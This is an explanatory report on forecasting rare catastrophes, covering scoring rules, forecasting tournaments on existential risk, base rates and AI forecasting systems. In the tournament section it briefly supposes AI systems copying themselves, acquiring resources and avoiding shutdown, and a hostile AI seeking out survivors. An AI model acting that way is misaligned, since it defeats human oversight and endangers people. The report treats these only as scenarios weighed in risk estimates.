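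Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a score that lets its user decide how bad each error is. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt.

This adds up the distance from the truth at every point between q and p, and gives extra weight to points near zero. A higher α makes underestimates costlier. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when someone estimates zero, unlike the logarithmic score. Parulekar and Liu then rescale the result so that a tenfold error counts about the same for a one-in-100,000 event as for a one-in-a-billion event. With ε left out, the formula gives these rescaled penalties, which only make sense compared within a column:

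| Estimate | α = 0 (squared error) | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too low | 0.4 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Ten times too high | 40.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The choice of α can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu compared ways of estimating how often a small language model would pick a particular word fragment as its next output. Their own method did best on two of three models when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When they set α at 2, an older method that tended to overestimate did best. Choosing α means deciding how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm, which is partly a political judgment.

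Calculating the score also requires the true probability, so it suits software better than world events, which nobody can rerun. Earlier researchers had established that probability by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Even then, a one-in-a-billion output would have appeared only about four times.

### Taleb and Tetlock

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks that even perfect answers to yes-or-no questions would miss what matters. His 2013 paper with Philip Tetlock, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, separates bets with a fixed payoff from real exposures, where the loss depends on how large the event is. Tetlock is the psychologist whose tournaments identified "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. He and Taleb have since disagreed about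 what this distinction implies.

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) compares a yes-or-no forecast of a "disaster" to a health insurance policy that pays the same lump sum to anyone who is "very ill". In one of his examples, Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself in 2007 against a "collapse" in the property market. According to CAIA, an association of investment analysts, the bank's hedges would have worked in a modest decline. The actual decline was much larger, and the bank lost $10 billion.

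Suppose two imaginary diseases each have a 1% chance a year of killing more than a million people. Above a million deaths, each doubling of the toll cuts the chance of exceeding it to an eighth of its previous value for the first disease, but only to 45% for the second. Outbreaks that kill more than a million people then kill 1.5 million on average for the first disease and 7.7 million for the second, so the expected toll from these outbreaks is 15,000 and 77,000 deaths a year, respectively. A forecaster who correctly gives a 1% chance for both diseases would miss this fivefold difference.

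Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that their tournaments were never meant to test forecasts of very unlikely events. American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, so the organisers chose events that experts considered 10% to 90% likely. They argue that better probabilities and awareness of systemic risk are compatible, because forecasters estimate how likely a threat is and policymakers decide how many false alarms they will tolerate. In their illustration, an ordinary forecaster who catches half of the real threats also raises the alarm in 31% of harmless cases, compared with 16% for a superforecaster who catches the same share.

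Tetlock and colleagues also point out that Taleb needs probabilities too. He accepts that some warnings are frivolous, and anyone who sorts serious warnings from frivolous ones is making a rough judgment of likelihood. Without such judgments, a vivid enough story about the Large Hadron Collider could have stopped physicists from switching it on. But Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their own methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and concede that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears.

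Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) rejected the proposed compromise in *The Probability Conflation*. They argue that skill at estimating the chance of crossing a threshold doesn't help estimate the harm beyond it, and that pandemics and wars have such heavy tails that their average harm is mathematically infinite. This can't be literally true of a disease with 8 billion possible victims, but it is a useful warning that the average may depend mostly on outbreaks worse than any on record.

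An obvious compromise is to ask about several thresholds. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% yearly chance of more than 1 million deaths, 0.3% of more than 10 million and 0.1% of more than 100 million. The expected toll must then be at least

(1 million × 1%) + (9 million × 0.3%) + (90 million × 0.1%) = 127,000 deaths a year.

This answers Taleb's complaint about severity fairly well, and an AI forecaster can answer twenty such questions as easily as one. But 90,000 of the 127,000 deaths come from the 0.1% figure, which is the hardest of the three to test. The probabilities are worth improving, as Tetlock argues, but Taleb is right that a good record on likelier events is little evidence of accuracy on the probability that matters most here.

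### No reference class and no theory

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can justify a figure for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters usually persuade sceptics of a probability in one of two ways. They can point to a reference class, a set of similar past events, as a car insurer does with the records of similar drivers. Or they can use a theory of how the event comes about. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has worked out what the suspect is looking for and where it might be.

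People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. The theories behind such forecasts are also weak. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by guessing how much the brain uses, but this doesn't address whether people could control the system. The forecasts therefore rest on the forecaster's judgment, and a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better justification than that.

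They argue that a good track record doesn't help much either in showing that a forecaster's very small probabilities are accurate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. By their calculation, telling them apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

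Those numbers are too pessimistic because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets swamps the difference between them. If both answer the same questions, separating their scores by two standard errors takes about 160,000 questions with the logarithmic score and 120,000 with the Brier score. Only the 1% of questions with a true chance below 1% affect the comparison, so a tournament made up entirely of those would need 1,200 to 1,600. An AI forecaster could answer them in a day. It is harder to find that many comparable rare events and wait for the results, and human extinction has no comparable events.

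The argument is much weaker for some other catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Pandemics fall in between. Planners have a short record of past pandemics and models of how diseases spread, but no law that gives the frequency of the worst ones.

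The forecasts they doubt could be too low as well as too high. They list only reasons why forecasters might overestimate the danger from AI, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. One reader objected in a comment below the essay that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader has a point, because showing that a 1% estimate has no foundation does not show that the risk is below 1%.

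### Precursors, replays and agreement

If a catastrophe is too rare for forecasts of it to be scored, forecasters can build a track record on events that would come before it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends this for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work. It proposes frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years ahead.

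For the ministry's virus, a new respiratory virus might start spreading between people in one year out of ten, and one in twenty of those viruses might go on to kill 2 million. Together, these give an annual chance of 1 in 200. A few decades of forecasts could show how well the AI tool predicts new outbreaks, but the one-in-twenty step would still be hard to test. Rejecting it at the 5% level would take 59 outbreaks in a row without a catastrophe, or about 590 years, which is hardly better than testing the 1 in 200 directly. Precursors are most useful when the chance of the last step can be estimated independently, as it can from physics for asteroids.

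Short-run accuracy may not show whose estimates of existential risk to trust. In a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

Simulated worlds can supply as many examples of a rare event as researchers need. If they replay a simulation 100,000 times from the same starting point, an event with a 1-in-200 chance will occur about 500 times, enough to estimate its probability to within about 9%. They can then check whether a forecaster who gets only a description of the starting point comes close. Simulations can also expose a bad choice of score. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), language models forecast a computer strategy game, and more capable models looked better on a single-threshold Brier score but worse on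 the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If a tool fails in a simple simulated world, it has a fault worth fixing before anyone relies on it. Success shows that it can handle the kinds of disaster the programmers included, at the frequency the program produces. Researchers can't use either result to estimate how often real viruses kill 2 million people.

Agreement among good forecasters is the quickest check, because nobody has to wait for the event. In "reciprocal scoring", organisers reward people for predicting another capable group's forecasts, hoping that the best way to do so is to work out the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to this method, to scoring on real outcomes, or to no reward for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring produced clearly better forecasts than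 no reward. It did slightly worse than scoring on real outcomes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

That is encouraging for questions where effort brings people closer to the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this applies to extinction from AI. They also note that people can now start from the published median of an earlier tournament and adjust it a little, in which case the forecasts would converge without anyone having learned anything.

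Participants in the 2022 tournament also predicted each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the best fifth of superforecasters at this task put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. The best predictors may have understood everyone's arguments and found the alarming ones weak. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with a typical view will predict others' forecasts well without understanding their arguments. If the typical superforecaster underestimates the risk, this test will favor people who make the same mistake.

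Agreement is also weak evidence if the forecasters drew on the same sources, as the AI tool and the committee did when they read the same newspapers. But if an epidemiologist's simulations, a count of past pandemics and an AI forecaster that had seen neither all gave about 1 in 200, the minister would have good reason to take the figure seriously.

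## What human forecasting tournaments show about catastrophic risk

An AI forecaster is worth buying only if it beats the people who could do the same job. The obvious people to compare it with are superforecasters, whom developers of AI forecasters use as their benchmark, and specialists in particular dangers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest forecasting tournament on threats to human survival.

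A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to this subject because feedback comes slowly. The new tournament therefore rewarded good arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

### Four months, 169 people

The tournament ran from June to October. A summary by Bridget Williams and the institute counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom worked at universities, research labs or think tanks. There were four stages:

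1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They discussed the questions online, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts.
3. The organisers mixed the two groups.
4. Each team read another team's arguments before people settled on their final forecasts.

Teams also wrote up the strongest arguments for their median forecast, the arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and any remaining disagreements. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030.

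The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. These thresholds are very high. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades. The ministry's virus, which kills one person in 30, would kill about 270 million people in a worldwide outbreak, a third of the number needed to qualify as a catastrophe.

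The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave the headline results in 2023. These are median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

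The superforecasters thought that nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4% versus about 2%), but that AI was more likely to cause extinction. A nuclear war could kill 800 million people and still leave survivors on remote islands, whereas a hostile AI might seek out the people there.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their extinction estimates was nearly the same for AI and nuclear war. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war.

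An eightfold gap is large enough to change how a ministry ranks risks. Taken at face value and spread over 78 years in a country of 60 million people, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI comes to about 2,900 expected deaths a year and the experts' 3% to about 23,000. The virus, at 10,000, falls between the two. The participants were less divided about funding. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, perhaps because they thought other dangers already received more money.

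### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants could earn money by persuading others, but the two sides ended about as far apart as they had started. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this is puzzling if people were weighing the evidence methodically, but makes more sense if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, with little fear of embarrassment if events proved them wrong. As support, they note that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

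Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly across the 59 questions. He also noticed no one among the experts who had substantial expertise in machine learning. Others remembered waiting more than a week for a reply to a comment. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the final forecasts may partly reflect who was patient enough to stay.

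The institute therefore tried again with a smaller group. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes a debate between 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. One side put the risk at about 25% and the other at about 0.1%. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the debate and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well, but the two sides converged very little.

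They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. The best one they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. For example, the sceptics said they would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if an independent evaluator found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they gave such a finding only a 1% chance of happening by 2030.

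The two sides agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest, and much of their disagreement was about timing. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI able to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work will exist by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

Two other findings from the original tournament make the experts' higher estimates harder to interpret. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated preventing human extinction as a priority. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war, perhaps because each estimate partly reflected a general view of how fragile the world is. A ministry that relied on one such pessimist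 might rank these hazards correctly, but it would overestimate all of them relative to floods and fires, which officials can count.

### 5%, or one in 15 million

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would be the cause. These fall between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates, and look like reasonable answers from people who have heard some of the arguments.

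The researchers then showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. This time, people gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The first answer, 5%, is 750,000 times the second, one in 15 million. In the ministry's country, a 5% chance of extinction would mean about 38,000 expected deaths a year, enough to put extinction near the top of any list of risks. A chance of one in 15 million would mean four expected deaths in total between now and 2100.

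The second survey introduced the odds format and the examples together, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from each. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write "1%" on a percentage scale because it is the smallest whole number above zero. After reading the examples about lightning and presidents, the same person may look for odds that make extinction seem rarer than those events. Neither answer is necessarily what the person believes, and they may not have a specific probability in mind at all.

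Experts and superforecasters did not take part in this experiment. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would leave a 750-fold difference, much larger than the gap between the two groups. Karger said in the interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

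The format of an estimate also affects how officials read it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because some readers take the larger denominator to mean the larger risk. A minister comparing the officials' 1 in 1,000 with the AI forecaster's 1 in 200 could therefore think the officials' estimate was the higher one. Writing the two estimates as "1 in 1,000" and "5 in 1,000" would be safer.

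A small probability that someone gives when asked once is therefore weak evidence even of that person's own opinion. A ministry could ask half of its committee for percentages and the other half for odds, and ask everyone whether the virus is more likely than some familiar event with a known rate. The committee has an estimate worth debating if the two halves differ by a factor of two, but not yet if they differ by a factor of a thousand.

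### Thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-run questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, and not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were far less accurate.

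Equal accuracy overall concealed different mistakes. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
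| MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

We should be careful about counting these as four separate failures, because progress in the same kind of model drove all four outcomes. Anyone who didn't foresee that progress was likely to get all four wrong.

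On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress, and the experts did so by more. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $3.50 from the experts and $4.50 from the superforecasters. The experts seem to have expected more change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

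Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of all their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat extending the trend. A ministry should therefore combine several forecasts and compare the result with an extension of the current trend.

These results don't show which group to believe about extinction, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including some about catastrophes by that date, but most forecasts on those were very low. The superforecasters, for example, gave a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2030, so if none happens, we will learn little about who was right.

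### Todd's scorecard

Forecasters continued to misjudge AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

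In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Most people on the same forecasting panel expected a lower score, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion in July.

The largest miss was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as recently as that summer, the top human forecasters and the top AI forecasters had both given this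 a 5% chance.

Todd chose the questions in the scorecard, so they are not a random sample of forecasts, and most concern a single field during a period when it happened to speed up. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Some predictions also expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

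Underestimating how fast AI improves does not imply an equally large underestimate of how likely it is to cause extinction. When the tournament's organisers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, their median forecast for extinction from AI rose substantially, to 1%, but remained well below the experts' 3%. Most superforecasters thought that even very capable AI would probably not kill everyone, and no benchmark result can show whether they were right.

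### Four pandemics in a hundred years

Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, published an unusually complete set of worked examples. The group estimated the chance that each of 16 possible calamities would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years.

For natural pandemics, they counted four in the previous hundred years: the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. This gives a rate of 4% a year, so the chance of at least one in ten years is

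1 − (1 − 0.04)^10 = 0.335, or 33.5%.

Even this estimate depends on what is counted. The 1918 influenza pandemic falls just outside the window, and extending the window to include it gives five pandemics in about 107 years and raises the ten-year figure to 38%. The forecasters also counted the individual years in which pandemics killed an equivalent share of the world's population, and found 12. Using 12% in the formula instead of 4% would give 72%, but this would be wrong because those years came in clusters. A year below the threshold was followed by one above it only four times.

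The next step is to adjust the estimate. Medicine is better than it was for most of the century, and governments learned something from COVID-19, which suggests lowering it. But people may refuse to accept restrictions a second time, travel spreads diseases faster, and bird flu and antibiotic resistance are worrying. Six forecasters gave answers between 10% and 30%, which they combined into 22%. That is about 2.5% a year, close to what Madhav and colleagues estimated from simulated epidemics for an event as deadly as COVID-19.

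Solar storms are harder. In 1859 the Carrington event, the largest on record, disrupted telegraph systems, and a storm that size today could damage power grids. Samotsvety considered several ways to estimate the chance of another in the next decade:

| Method | Chance per decade |
|---|---|
| Fit a curve to recent storms and extend it to the extremes | 0.7% |
| Assume an even chance that the next one comes within 165 years, the time since the last | 4.1% |
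| Use older reconstructed records, which suggest one every 151 years | 6.4% |
| Laplace's rule of succession: add one to the events and two to the years | 11.3% |

The highest figure is 16 times the lowest, and each method is defensible. The forecasters then had to guess how likely such a storm was to kill a million people, and their guesses ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Their final estimates ran from 0.00066% to 0.71%, a difference of about a thousandfold.

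### What to do when the count is zero

One reading of these results is that base rates are the best available way to correct the tendency to overestimate vivid risks. The tournament took place during a pandemic, when people would normally be too frightened of the next one. Astral Codex Ten estimated from the historical record that there was about a 20% chance of a very severe natural plague by 2100, but the experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, presumably because medicine has improved. They may have adjusted too far, but they clearly weren't panicking. Both groups used good historical records where these existed, and they also gave similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency.

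The same habit can lead forecasters to neglect anything that has not happened before. Astral Codex Ten argues that the groups disagreed only about unprecedented events, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and hostile AI. Many superforecasters doubted the danger from AI because people had been overpromising about AI for 75 years. They were using that history as a kind of base rate, and it made their forecasts on the benchmarks badly wrong. Samotsvety's forecasters showed a similar pattern of disagreement. Their highest estimate for natural pandemics was three times their lowest, while their estimates for AI ranged from 1% to 40%.

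A lack of precedent doesn't always produce disagreement, though. The tournament also asked about a 70% fall in world production of the main crops within three years. Nothing like it is on record, but Williams reports that both groups put the chance by 2100 at around 6%. Most forecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause, and several teams cited a 2022 study of what a nuclear war would do to agriculture. A shared model of how the disaster would unfold seems to have helped them agree, as past cases do for ordinary plagues.

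I think the AI errors came less from relying on base rates than from the choice of history. People who looked at past AI hype expected disappointment, while anyone extending the recent benchmark results would have expected rapid progress. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, extending the trend beat most individuals. Todd describes a milder version of the same problem, in which early forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the older, slower one. Averaging in the longer record is usually good practice, but it leads to errors when the process behind the trend has changed.

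Samotsvety's forecasters also gave a 21% chance that "the unexpected", meaning something not otherwise on their list, would kill more than a million people in a single year of the coming decade, almost as high as their figure for natural pandemics. One of them suggested basing this estimate on how many past catastrophes would have surprised people at the time, which gives forecasters something to count when a risk has no precedent. Officials couldn't use an entry like this on the ministry's register to decide which laboratory to build, but it would give them a reason to pay for spare hospital beds and emergency stocks that are useful in many kinds of disaster.

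A ministry estimating the risk of a pandemic from a respiratory virus can start from the number of past pandemics and debate how to adjust it. For an engineered pathogen that has never caused a pandemic, that number is zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on what the forecaster uses instead. When a person or a program gives such a hazard a tiny probability, officials should ask which past events or which model it is based on before they lower the hazard's priority.

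## How AI forecasters work and how accurate they are

Officials need to know roughly how an AI forecaster arrived at a tiny probability for a hazard before they can judge that number. The forecasting company Cassi AI has one of the most accurate systems. In July 2026, it was the highest-ranked AI system on ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters.

### From a question to a probability

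The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how Cassi's system works. Given the ministry's question, "Will a new respiratory virus kill more than 2 million people in this country before 2037?", it would go through these steps:

1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. It might ask how often new respiratory viruses have spread between people, how deadly they were and how quickly the country could get a vaccine.
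2. The system runs the searches and collects up-to-date material.
3. It filters the results for relevance and recency. A report on last month's bird flu cases would probably survive, but a history of the 1918 pandemic might not.
4. Several models read what is left, and each gives a forecast with its reasoning.
5. Another language model examines the reasoning and produces the final probability.

Other systems use the same methods to different degrees. The bot that won the spring 2026 tournament on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran several kinds of news search in parallel and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* also describes the platform's own, much simpler bots, which search the internet, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the answers. The best of these bots came 18th out of 173.

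Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks the main advantage of AI forecasters is how much research they can do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville writes that a language model can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The systems also make mistakes that a careful person would avoid, such as misapplying the rules of probability or failing to read a web page that relies on JavaScript.

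Some design choices that improve scores on ordinary questions could cause trouble with rare catastrophes. Metaculus prompts its simple bots to lean towards the status quo, because change is usually slow. This is good advice for most questions, and about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved "No". But if a model's base rate already includes the quiet years, leaning further towards the status quo could count them twice. The prompt also specifies the form "ZZ%" for probabilities, which encourages whole numbers. The virus's chance of appearing in any one year is 0.5%, so rounding would make it either zero or double its true value.

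According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts. This limits the penalty when a near-certain forecast turns out wrong. Suppose the minimum is 1%. A virus with a 1-in-200 yearly chance of killing 2 million people and an eruption with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing as many would both get a forecast of 1%, or 20,000 expected deaths a year. That overestimates the first risk by a factor of two and the second by a factor of 1,000, so a ministry couldn't use the forecasts to decide which to prepare for.

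The method used to combine forecasts also affects the result. Suppose that six of ten models put a risk at 0.1%, and the other four put it at 5% because their searches turned up a worrying laboratory report. The average is about 2.1%, but the median is 0.1%, the same as if no search had turned up the report. Metaculus takes the median when it combines bots' answers to yes-or-no questions. A model that processes the reasoning behind each forecast, like the one in Cassi's last step, could give the four more weight for their better evidence, although it could also discount them as outliers.

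Combining forecasts removes accidental errors, such as one model misreading a date, but not errors that the models share. In a survey after the spring tournament, the ten highest-ranked botmakers who replied had all used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine had used GPT-5.4. Their bots are therefore less independent of one another than ten human forecasters would be.

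### ForecastBench and the July result

ForecastBench tests models on questions about events that have not happened yet, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates and regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so traders read a price of 36 cents as a 36% chance.

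In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters' median forecast and systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the case that they match the superforecasters is weaker. The tests could have missed a real difference, which is more likely when the margins of error are wide.

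Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named system to do so. AI systems had already caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 entries were ahead on an early leaderboard that covers only such questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgment because many concern one-off events with no obvious table to look up.

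The institute acknowledges substantial limits to its comparison. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the questions AI systems face now, and that estimate gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 to replace the ageing comparison, along with questions that ask for a range of values instead of a single probability. The range questions would address how severe an event might be, which yes-or-no questions leave out.

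### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the ageing baseline by hiring ten professional forecasters each season and giving them a sample of the bots' questions. The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which are hidden from the bots.

The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The last column shows the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome to get each average score on a single question where the professionals gave it 60%.

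| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability if professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side. The summer result was close to a tie, with a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

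The figures are for a team of the ten best bots, chosen by their scores on questions the professionals did not answer. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, so a ministry that bought an average bot, or averaged every bot on the market, would do much worse. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

Public contests have produced more flattering rankings. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, one of the platform's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 participants, in the top 3%. But many of the people it beat had answered only a few questions. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 participants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

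### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the July announcement within days. In *Not So Fast*, it objected to comparing AI systems that improve every few months with people who forecast once, in July 2024, and mostly alone. Superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, and teams have done better than individuals in experiments.

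It also complained that many of the questions favor forecasters who look things up. The institute had offered "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" as an example of a market question, but climate records provide much of the answer. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new political situations and emerging risks, for which there is little data.

Superforecasters had raised similar doubts before AI caught up. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* covers a survey published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, but several thought this would mean little. One noted that new systems were entering every two weeks, so one of them would eventually beat the human score by chance.

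Good Judgment has a commercial reason to make these arguments, but most of them are sound criticisms of ForecastBench. They apply less to the Metaculus results, which came out later. Those tournaments used live professionals who could talk to one another, and the professionals' lead still shrank almost to nothing. In July Good Judgment could cite Metaculus's earlier finding that professionals led "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results superseded it.

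### Copying the market

ForecastBench also gives forecasters the market price for each market question from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment pointed to an earlier finding by the institute that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A model could get that result by repeating the price with small changes. GPT-4.5 is an old model and was not among the leaders in July, so the finding is little evidence about the leading systems, but it is a reason to check whether their forecasts also closely track the prices.

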